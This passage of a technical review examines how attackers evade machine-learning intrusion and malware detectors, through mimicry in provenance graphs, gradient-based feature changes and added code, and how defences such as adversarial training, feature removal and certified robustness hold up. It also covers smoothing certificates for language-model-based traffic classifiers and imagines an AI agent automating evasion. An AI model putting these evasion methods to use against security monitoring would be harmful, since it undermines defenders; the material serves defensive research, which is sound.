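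An attacker can easily make a few extra connections, but choosing them this well requires full knowledge of the detector. A less informed attacker would have to use a surrogate and probably make more connections. Zhao and Hassan cite earlier work in which attackers without full knowledge also evaded detection on the LANL data. Zhao and Hassan could not run the attack on the other two detectors, Pikachu and Anomal-E, and stress that this does not make those detectors robust.

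### Mimicry in provenance graphs

A provenance graph records what happened inside a computer. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are events such as a process reading a file or starting another process. Detectors based on these graphs use much more context than a short window of system calls provides, so classical mimicry attacks might seem harder to carry out.

*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed that mimicry still works against graph detectors. *Marlin* (2024) describes the attack as adding harmless activity or structures to the graph. This is effective when a detector judges a process by the mixture of events around it. If 20 of 40 nearby events are unusual, adding 960 ordinary ones reduces the unusual share from 50% to 2% without removing any malicious events. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of host-based detection,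 the attacks evaded every graph detector in the 2023 study without changing what the intrusion achieved.

Newer detectors try to prevent this dilution. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) describes one that scores individual nodes by their attributes, their place in the graph and their causal links, and raises an alarm if at least four of seven votes agree. In the paper's own test of Goyal and colleagues' attack, with 1,000 to 5,000 added edges, performance fell modestly but the malicious nodes remained visible.

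*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns what each kind of process normally does. Activity added by an attacker can then raise suspicion, because events that are harmless for a web browser may look strange for a printing service. Detection performance stayed stable when the detector's designers ran the attack's published code on one data set.

Both tests reuse an attack designed for earlier detectors. An attacker who knew how *ProvAgent* works would add activity that suits the compromised process, and an attacker facing a vote would try to change four of the seven results. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban point out that earlier evasions, which hide malicious events among frequent ones, were mostly designed without considering detectors that use the meaning and order of events. It is therefore unsurprising that such an attack fails against a newer detector.

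Another defence, R-CAID, links each node to the root cause of its activity, so extra events after a break-in should do less to disguise a process. *SoK* adds that mimicry leaves the records accurate, and that deleting or falsifying them is a different problem, outside the scope of most of these detectors. Switching to hand-written rules would not solve the mimicry problem either, since small changes to commands can evade many public rules.

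### Adversarial training and regularisation

Adversarial training adds altered attacks to the training data with their correct labels. For a neural network with parameters θ, it aims to solve

minimise over θ the average of [the highest loss over all changes δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature j].

Robust SVMs have the same aim, but for a linear SVM a simple formula gives the worst change. Training a neural network requires searching for that change, so the protection is limited by the quality of the search.

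Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, trained neural networks on 42 traffic features from the UNSW-NB15 data set. Their method, LARAR, combines adversarial training with several regularisation terms. One term measures how far an attack shifts the values in each hidden layer and is meant to penalise large shifts. The table gives the share of items classified correctly when each feature can change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The FGSM attack takes a single step, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones.

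| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Attack planned on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

Training on attacks more than tripled accuracy under PGD without reducing ordinary accuracy, but the result is still poor. With two classes, a detector that always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time under any attack.

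Even the 33.2% may be too optimistic. PGD should do more damage than FGSM because it can correct its direction after each step, but it did less damage to both adversarially trained networks. Its ten steps of 0.01 could move each feature only 0.1 from its random starting point, a third of the permitted change. On the other hand, the attacks altered all the features, and a real attacker cannot directly control all of them.

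The layer penalty also did not work as intended. The penalty had a trainable weight for each of the two layers, and training moved both weights from 1 to about −19. A negative weight rewards larger shifts instead of penalising them, so the other terms in the loss must have made the shifts shrink during training.

Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not apply to their detectors, because these learn from normal data and the defender has no examples of attacks. When Han and colleagues tried it on Kitsune, the benefit was small and varied between attacks. Retraining made it harder to find target features for an attack but did not stop attackers from manipulating the most vulnerable features.

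### Removing features that attackers can change

Han and colleagues had more success by removing those features. They simulated their own attack, measured how far it could move each feature towards its target, and deleted the 20% of features that it could manipulate most easily. In most cases this reduced the evasion rate by more than 50%, while the F1 score without an attack changed by no more than 5%. Removing the same number of features by a standard method, which keeps the features most useful for classification, helped only in some cases.

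This defence depends on the simulated attack. An attacker with other tools may find different features easy to change. The remaining 80% of features are harder, but not impossible, to manipulate.

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts the features of a network flow by how much control the attacker has over them. The attacker can directly change a flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. Totals and rates depend on these, so the attacker can change them only indirectly. The attacker cannot set the number of packets and bytes that come back. A detector that used only the features the attacker cannot set would be hard to evade directly but would lose much of its evidence.

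They keep all thirteen features and place a filter in front of the intrusion detector instead. The filter has one small classifier per feature, trained to recognise flows altered by their own attack, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. They report that it catches most of the altered flows. Because each classifier uses a single feature, the filter can easily miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, although features such as packets per second capture some combinations. Like Bunzel and Siwakoti's detectors, it also learns the traces of one attack.

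### Simpler models

A simpler model might give an attacker less to exploit. Han and colleagues tested this by running their attack against several classifiers with the same features. An isolation forest, one of the simplest, splits the data at random and treats items isolated after only a few splits as anomalous. The table gives evasion rates.

| Classifier | Botnet, packet features | Botnet, flow features | Denial of service, packet features | Denial of service, flow features |
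|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune's autoencoders | 99.4% | 38.9% | 55.9% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 45.2% | 38.8% | 50.6% | 50.4% |
| SVM | 40.3% | 84.6% | 79.6% | 40.9% |
| Isolation forest | 33.6% | 37.3% | 17.7% | 26.0% |

The isolation forest did best in this table, but the SVM was the easiest to evade in two of the four tests, so a model's simplicity alone explains little about how well it resists evasion. The features can matter as much as the model. On botnet traffic, switching from packet to flow features cut the autoencoders' evasion rate by more than half but doubled the SVM's.

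Zhao and Hassan examined the same question for graphs with GIDS-Lite, a detector without a graph neural network. It describes each edge by 296 numbers, including how often and how recently the two computers have connected. It applies PCA with twelve components and scores the edge by its reconstruction error, much like a linear autoencoder. Pikachu, the slowest competing detector, took 17.1 hours on its largest task, while GIDS-Lite ran in under two minutes on the data set used to time it.

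They compared detectors by average precision. To compute it, they ranked all edges from most to least suspicious, calculated the share of attacks among the edges from the top of the ranking down to each attack edge, and averaged these shares. The table's last column gives GIDS-Lite's detection rate when 1% of harmless edges raise an alarm.

| Data | GIDS-Lite | Best other detector | GIDS-Lite detection at 1% false positives |
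|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 0.322 | 0.915 (Pikachu) | 9% |
| LANL | 0.510 | 0.620 (VGRNN) | 62% |
| CI-2017 | 0.980 | 0.808 (Pikachu) | 94% |
| OpTC | 0.993 | 0.987 (Pikachu) | 0% |

GIDS-Lite ranked first on two of the four data sets, but its result on OpTC means little because attacks made up 97.6% of the edges in the OpTC test data, so a random ranking would already score about 0.976.

The detectors also cannot all have ranked the same edges. GIDS-Lite's OpTC test had 230 harmless edges and 9,389 attack edges. Any ranking of these edges would score at least 0.91, yet Euler scored 0.133. On CI-2017 the lowest possible score was 0.17, but Argus and Euler both scored below 0.001. These comparisons therefore do not show that GIDS-Lite's model is better than theirs.

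Preparing the data differently can change a detector's score more than changing the model. When Zhao and Hassan gave the detectors a common set of events, labels and rules for building graphs, VGRNN's average precision on LANL rose from 0.002 to 0.620, while Anomal-E's score on CI-2017 fell from 0.875 to 0.605. Argus scored 0.760 on OpTC when each graph covered six minutes, but 0.033 when each covered 150 minutes.

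The covering-edge attack in its original form does not work on GIDS-Lite, which has no graph neural network to supply the gradients. Its features can still be manipulated, so Zhao and Hassan calculated the smallest feature change that would hide each detected attack edge. The median change was 1.8 standard deviations on CI-2017, 1.9 on OpTC, 3.3 on LANL and 12.4 on Campus. GIDS-Lite was therefore easiest to evade on CI-2017 and OpTC, the two data sets where it ranked first.

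When the attacker could change only the history of the two computers' connections, the median rose to 7.7 units on CI-2017, and 98% of the detected edges on Campus became impossible to hide. Many of the other features are fixed numbers that identify each computer, so an attacker can change them only by working from or connecting to a different computer.

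## How robustness is tested and proved

An evasion rate means little without the conditions of the test. Replayed sensor readings hid every attack on a simulated water network when the attacker controlled all the sensors, but only some when they controlled a few. Testers should therefore fix five things before they run any attack:

- what the attacker knows about the detector, and whether they can query it;
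- which changes they can make, such as adding packets but not removing them;
- the budget, or how much they can change in total;
- what the altered attack must still achieve, and how to check that it does;
- the false positive rate at which the detector runs.

Testers set the false positive rate by choosing the alarm threshold on harmless data, then keep that threshold throughout the test. If they lowered it after seeing the altered attacks, the detector would catch more of them, but an operator could not have known in advance which threshold to choose.

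### From altered numbers to working attacks

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi and colleagues, sets out four conditions for an attack on real objects:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make the changes automatically, for example by adding code to a program.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object still does its job. No general method can decide whether two programs behave the same, so testers run both through a set of automated tests.
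- **Plausibility.** The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes survive simple cleaning steps, such as deleting code that never runs.

Several earlier attacks fall short of these conditions. One added permissions to an Android app's manifest, but a defender can look for permissions the app never uses. Another left traces that simple checks can find in the altered programs. A third changed apps so heavily that they may have stopped working properly.

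A feature vector that would evade detection may not match any real object. Suppose a detector records a flow's packet count, total bytes and average packet size, and an attack flow has the values (10, 5,000, 500). A gradient attack might produce (10, 5,000, 550), which is impossible because 5,000 bytes in 10 packets average 500. The attacker can reach an average of 550 by adding one packet of 1,050 bytes, but that changes the vector to (11, 6,050, 550).

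Modifying a real program to change one feature can unintentionally change others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These can help or hinder the evasion, so the attacker has to search among changes to the program and check the detector's score after each one. A limit on the size of the feature change also becomes less meaningful, because copying one piece of code into an app may change many features at once and still look ordinary, while a tiny change to a single feature may be impossible. Tests on feature vectors alone can therefore make a detector look weaker or stronger than it is.

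### Eight attacks on fifteen detectors

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, compared fifteen models on NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges network flows from several intrusion data sets. Alatawi used eight standard methods to alter attack flows to fool one of the models, a neural network that served as the surrogate. All fifteen models were then tested on harmless flows, 230,879 unaltered attacks and 205,224 altered ones.

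The average detection rate fell from 87% to 67%. The 67% covers both altered and unaltered attacks, so it understates the damage. Calculated from the numbers of flows, the detection rate for altered attacks alone was only about 44%. The paper gives the average evasion rate as 41% in one place and 56% in another, and this calculation supports 56%.

The table shows four of the models. The false positive rates and the last column follow from Alatawi's rounded results, so they are approximate.

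| Detector | False positives | Unaltered attacks detected | Altered attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1% | 97% | 29% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network) | 1% | 91% | 68% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 6% | 98% | 75% |
| Linear SVM | 16% | 82% | 63% |

The linear SVM seems far more robust than the random forest, but it flags about one harmless flow in six. LightGBM, which Alatawi ranks as the most robust, has about six times the forest's false positive rate. Because the models' false positive rates differ, the test cannot show which one resists evasion best. The perceptron's result is more convincing, because the perceptron detected more than twice as many altered flows as the forest at a similar false positive rate.

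Alatawi also compared three defences. Combining the strongest models by voting, or by training another model on their outputs, left evasion rates of 52% to 60%, about the same as the average single model. Against PGD, the ensembles let 98% of altered flows through. Retraining the models on altered flows lowered the average evasion rate to 25%, and an ensemble of boosted trees trained the same way lowered it to 3%. Only ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from a model's outputs, still had much success against this ensemble, at 27%.

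The 3% is weak evidence of robustness to new attacks, because the training and test flows came from the same eight methods and the same surrogate. A separate classifier could tell with 97% accuracy which method had altered a flow, so the methods leave distinctive traces, and the ensemble may just have learned to recognise those traces. Alatawi did not test a method missing from the training data or an attacker who targeted the ensemble itself.

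### Accuracy on clean data

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked whether the most accurate detector is also the most robust. They trained three models on ACI-IoT-2023, which contains 1.23 million flows from a network of smart devices and includes eleven kinds of attack. The table shows the share of flows each model classified correctly when every feature could change by up to 0.01 or 0.1 standard deviations.

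| Model | No attack | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |

At the smallest change, the models rank in exactly the reverse order. The forest did worst even though it faced a less direct attack. It has no gradients to follow, so Raj and colleagues designed the attacks against the "CNN" and then tested them on the forest.

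They conclude that accuracy and robustness are inversely related, but three models whose clean accuracies differ by less than one percentage point cannot establish that. Alatawi's results support the more modest conclusion that accuracy on clean data does not predict robustness in either direction. Random forest and XGBoost, both tree-based models, had the same balanced accuracy on clean data, 98%, but XGBoost detected about 48% of altered flows and random forest only 29%.

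The forest's collapse may also have a simpler explanation. Its accuracy of 26.8% almost equals the share of harmless flows in the test set, and its F1 score matches that of a detector that labels everything harmless. The features included each flow's ID number and timestamp. If each attack ran at its own time in the laboratory, a forest could tell the attacks apart by time alone, and a slight change to the timestamp could then ruin its predictions. An intruder can choose when to attack but cannot set the ID number a flow gets in the data set.

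The network that Raj and colleagues call a convolutional neural network (CNN) has six fully connected layers and no convolutions, so their test provides no evidence about CNNs, which they recommend for real use.

Neither comparison produced any traffic. Alatawi describes the attacks as changes to features, not packets, and Raj and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would break the packets. Both tests measure how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input numbers. High sensitivity is a reason to distrust a model, but it does not show how often an intruder would succeed. Han, Wang and colleagues' attack on Kitsune is better evidence of that, because they replayed the altered traffic on a network and checked that it still worked.

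### Exact proofs for linear detectors

A test can find an evasion but cannot prove that none exists. Such a proof is called a certificate, and it shows that no change within a stated limit alters the detector's decision. The "certified robustness" scores that Raj and colleagues report are not certificates, because their formula gives the average distance between flows of the same class and does not involve the detector.

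For a linear SVM, the proof is a short calculation. If the attacker can change feature j by any amount between lⱼ and uⱼ, the lowest score they can reach is

g(x) + Σ min(wⱼlⱼ, wⱼuⱼ).

If this is above zero, the detector will raise an alarm whatever the attacker does within these limits.

Suppose a detector gives each packet sent a weight of 0.03 and each byte sent a weight of −0.0004, and an attack flow scores 1.5. The attacker can add up to 20 packets and 3,000 bytes but cannot remove anything. Extra packets would raise the score, so the worst case is 3,000 extra bytes and no extra packets. This lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.3, which is still above zero, so the alarm is certain. The certificate holds for any addition of fewer than 3,750 bytes. If the attacker can also remove 12 packets, the score can fall by another 0.36, to −0.06, and the certificate fails.

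Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, prove that this kind of calculation is exact for a two-class linear SVM. When the certificate fails, the worst-case values form a feature vector that evades detection. It is possible that no real flow has those values, so a failed certificate does not prove that a working attack exists. A successful certificate is reliable only if the limits include every side effect. For example, if extra bytes also make a flow last longer and the detector uses duration, the limits must allow for the longer duration.

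A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. A detector that flags everything cannot be evaded, so a certified detection rate should be reported with the false positive rate.

### Kernel SVMs

A kernel SVM is harder to check because each feature enters the score many times, once for every support vector. Ranzato and Zanella's tool, SAVer, uses abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of programs. It runs the SVM's calculation on a range of inputs at once.

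The simplest version replaces each number with an interval, which can be very imprecise. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. With hundreds of support vectors, such errors can make the result useless.

SAVer therefore also writes each feature as its original value plus an unknown, such as 5 + e₁, where e₁ lies between −1 and 1. Both copies of the feature contain the same e₁, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Operations such as squaring or taking an exponential don't preserve this form exactly, so SAVer collects the resulting errors in one extra term.

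Ranzato and Zanella compare the two methods on a polynomial SVM with four support vectors and two features, each of which can change by up to 1. Intervals put the score between −9.23 and 12.74, which includes both positive and negative scores and so doesn't prove that the decision is safe. The method with unknowns puts it between 0.20 and 3.07, so no permitted change can alter the decision. This method may still fail to certify a safe decision, but it never certifies one that an attacker could change.

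SAVer was tested on images of digits and clothing. With every pixel free to change by up to 3% of its range, it proved that all of a Gaussian-kernel SVM's decisions on a set of 100 digits would stay the same. A different tool, which checks neural networks, proved this for about 80% of one network's decisions and 10% of another's. Some of that gap may come from the tools rather than the models.

Checking an image took at most half a second. The time grows with the number of support vectors, so an SVM with few of them, like the RSVM on system calls, should be quick to check. Ranzato and Zanella used no security data, and an equal small change to every feature is a poor description of an attacker who adds packets or code.

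### Certificates from random noise

Large neural networks are usually too complex for such calculations. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If an attacker makes a small change to the input, the distribution of noisy copies barely shifts, so only a limited share of the answers can change.

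With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if a share p of the noisy copies gets the most common answer and p is above one half, no change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p below it. For p = 0.84 it is about 1, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius R is about 0.25. In practice p comes from a sample, so the certificate uses a cautious lower estimate and holds with high probability, not with certainty.

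*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies randomized smoothing to LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, language models that classify network flows from a written list of their features. It adds noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as ports, flags and the number of packets sent. Each certificate uses 200 noisy copies of the flow.

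The attacker in Li's study can change each of these features by up to 0.05 on the detector's scale. With k such features, the total change has length at most 0.05√k, so the certified radius must be at least that large. The table gives the share of test flows that the models classified correctly and certified at this radius.

| Data set | Features with noise | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
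|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

Li first had to train the models on noisy flows. For RT-IoT2022, Li used four noisy copies of each training flow instead of two, because two copies gave shares of only 3.0% and 3.6%. Each test used 120 to 168 flows, and Li did not report a separate false positive rate.

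### What a radius means in packets and bytes

To interpret a radius, an operator has to convert it back into the original units. If one unit on the detector's scale equals sⱼ packets or bytes of feature j, the certificate covers changes δⱼ for which

Σ (δⱼ/sⱼ)² ≤ R².

Suppose the detector divides packet counts by 1,000 and byte counts by 1,000,000, the largest values it expects. A radius of 0.187 then covers 187 extra packets or 187,000 extra bytes, but not both. An attacker who adds 100 packets can add only about 158,000 bytes and stay within the radius.

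If the detector instead divides by the standard deviations, say 20 packets and 5,000 bytes, the same radius covers only 3 packets or 935 bytes. Li describes the scaling both ways, so readers cannot convert the published radii into packets or bytes.

With 200 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, the certificates also cannot cover a change to even one TCP flag, a yes/no marker in a packet's header that Li lists among the features an attacker can set. Switching a flag moves an input by at least 1 on either scale, and the largest possible radius at these settings is about 0.46. More noise gives larger radii, but the models then usually classify fewer flows correctly.

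Sending more packets can change a flow's packet rate, which Li classes as only indirectly controllable and leaves out of the certificate. If the detector uses such a feature, an attacker may leave the certified region even when the number of added packets is well within the limit.

Ordinary smoothing adds noise to every feature, so it covers these side effects within its radius. When Li properly trained models for ordinary smoothing, they certified more flows than the traffic-specific method in three of six comparisons at a radius of 0.05. With four noisy copies per training flow, they did so in only one of six. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies robustness to the changes an attacker makes to traffic by padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy ones.

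### Certificates for malware

Gaussian noise makes little sense for a program's bytes, because their values are codes, not quantities. *RS-Del* (2023) instead deletes bytes at random and certifies an edit distance, which counts the bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes for a deletion method, but describes that limit as too small to stop many current attacks. It would cover the 13-byte changes that fooled Magika, but not an attack that copies whole pieces of code into a program.

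Other methods classify parts of a file separately and combine the results by vote. Suppose a detector divides a file into 100 blocks and 80 look malicious. An attacker who overwrites bytes in three blocks can change at most three votes, so at least 77 blocks still look malicious. This works well against changes to one short stretch of the file, but less well against changes spread throughout it. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) extends smoothing from bytes to other malware features by grouping them, removing some and adding noise to others.

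### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out most of the known attacks on learned detectors. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It notes that academics attacked some production systems without malice, so it is unclear who would do the same with malicious intent. Nasr and colleagues were also doing research when they got a malicious PDF through Gmail.

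NIST's examples of phishing pages with altered images are better evidence of what criminals do. They show that simple changes can make a commercial detector's classifications less certain, but they don't show how many pages evaded it completely.

In a 2023 paper by researchers from industry and universities, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for more sophisticated attackers but could not identify any who had computed gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this finding for network intrusions. It argues that outsiders cannot see a detector's gradients or easily query it, and that changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. On this view, resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks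 bring little benefit.

Herzog and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen code to Android malware hid most of it, even from Sec-SVM. A defender should therefore test simple, blind changes before more elaborate ones.

The lack of known gradient attacks is weak evidence that more capable attackers pose no threat, because a successful evasion raises no alarm, and an investigator who later finds the altered file may not be able to tell how the attacker designed it. Attackers can also optimise without gradients. Nasr and colleagues describe an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the most effective change and repeats. This requires only a copy of the detector or some other way to see its scores.

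None of these cases documents an intruder using an AI system to evade a learned detector in 2025 or 2026. Apruzzese and colleagues' search is too old to show whether AI has since changed attackers' methods. An AI agent that can write and run code could automate the trial and error that Nasr and colleagues describe, but their paper presents it as a possible attack rather than an observed one.
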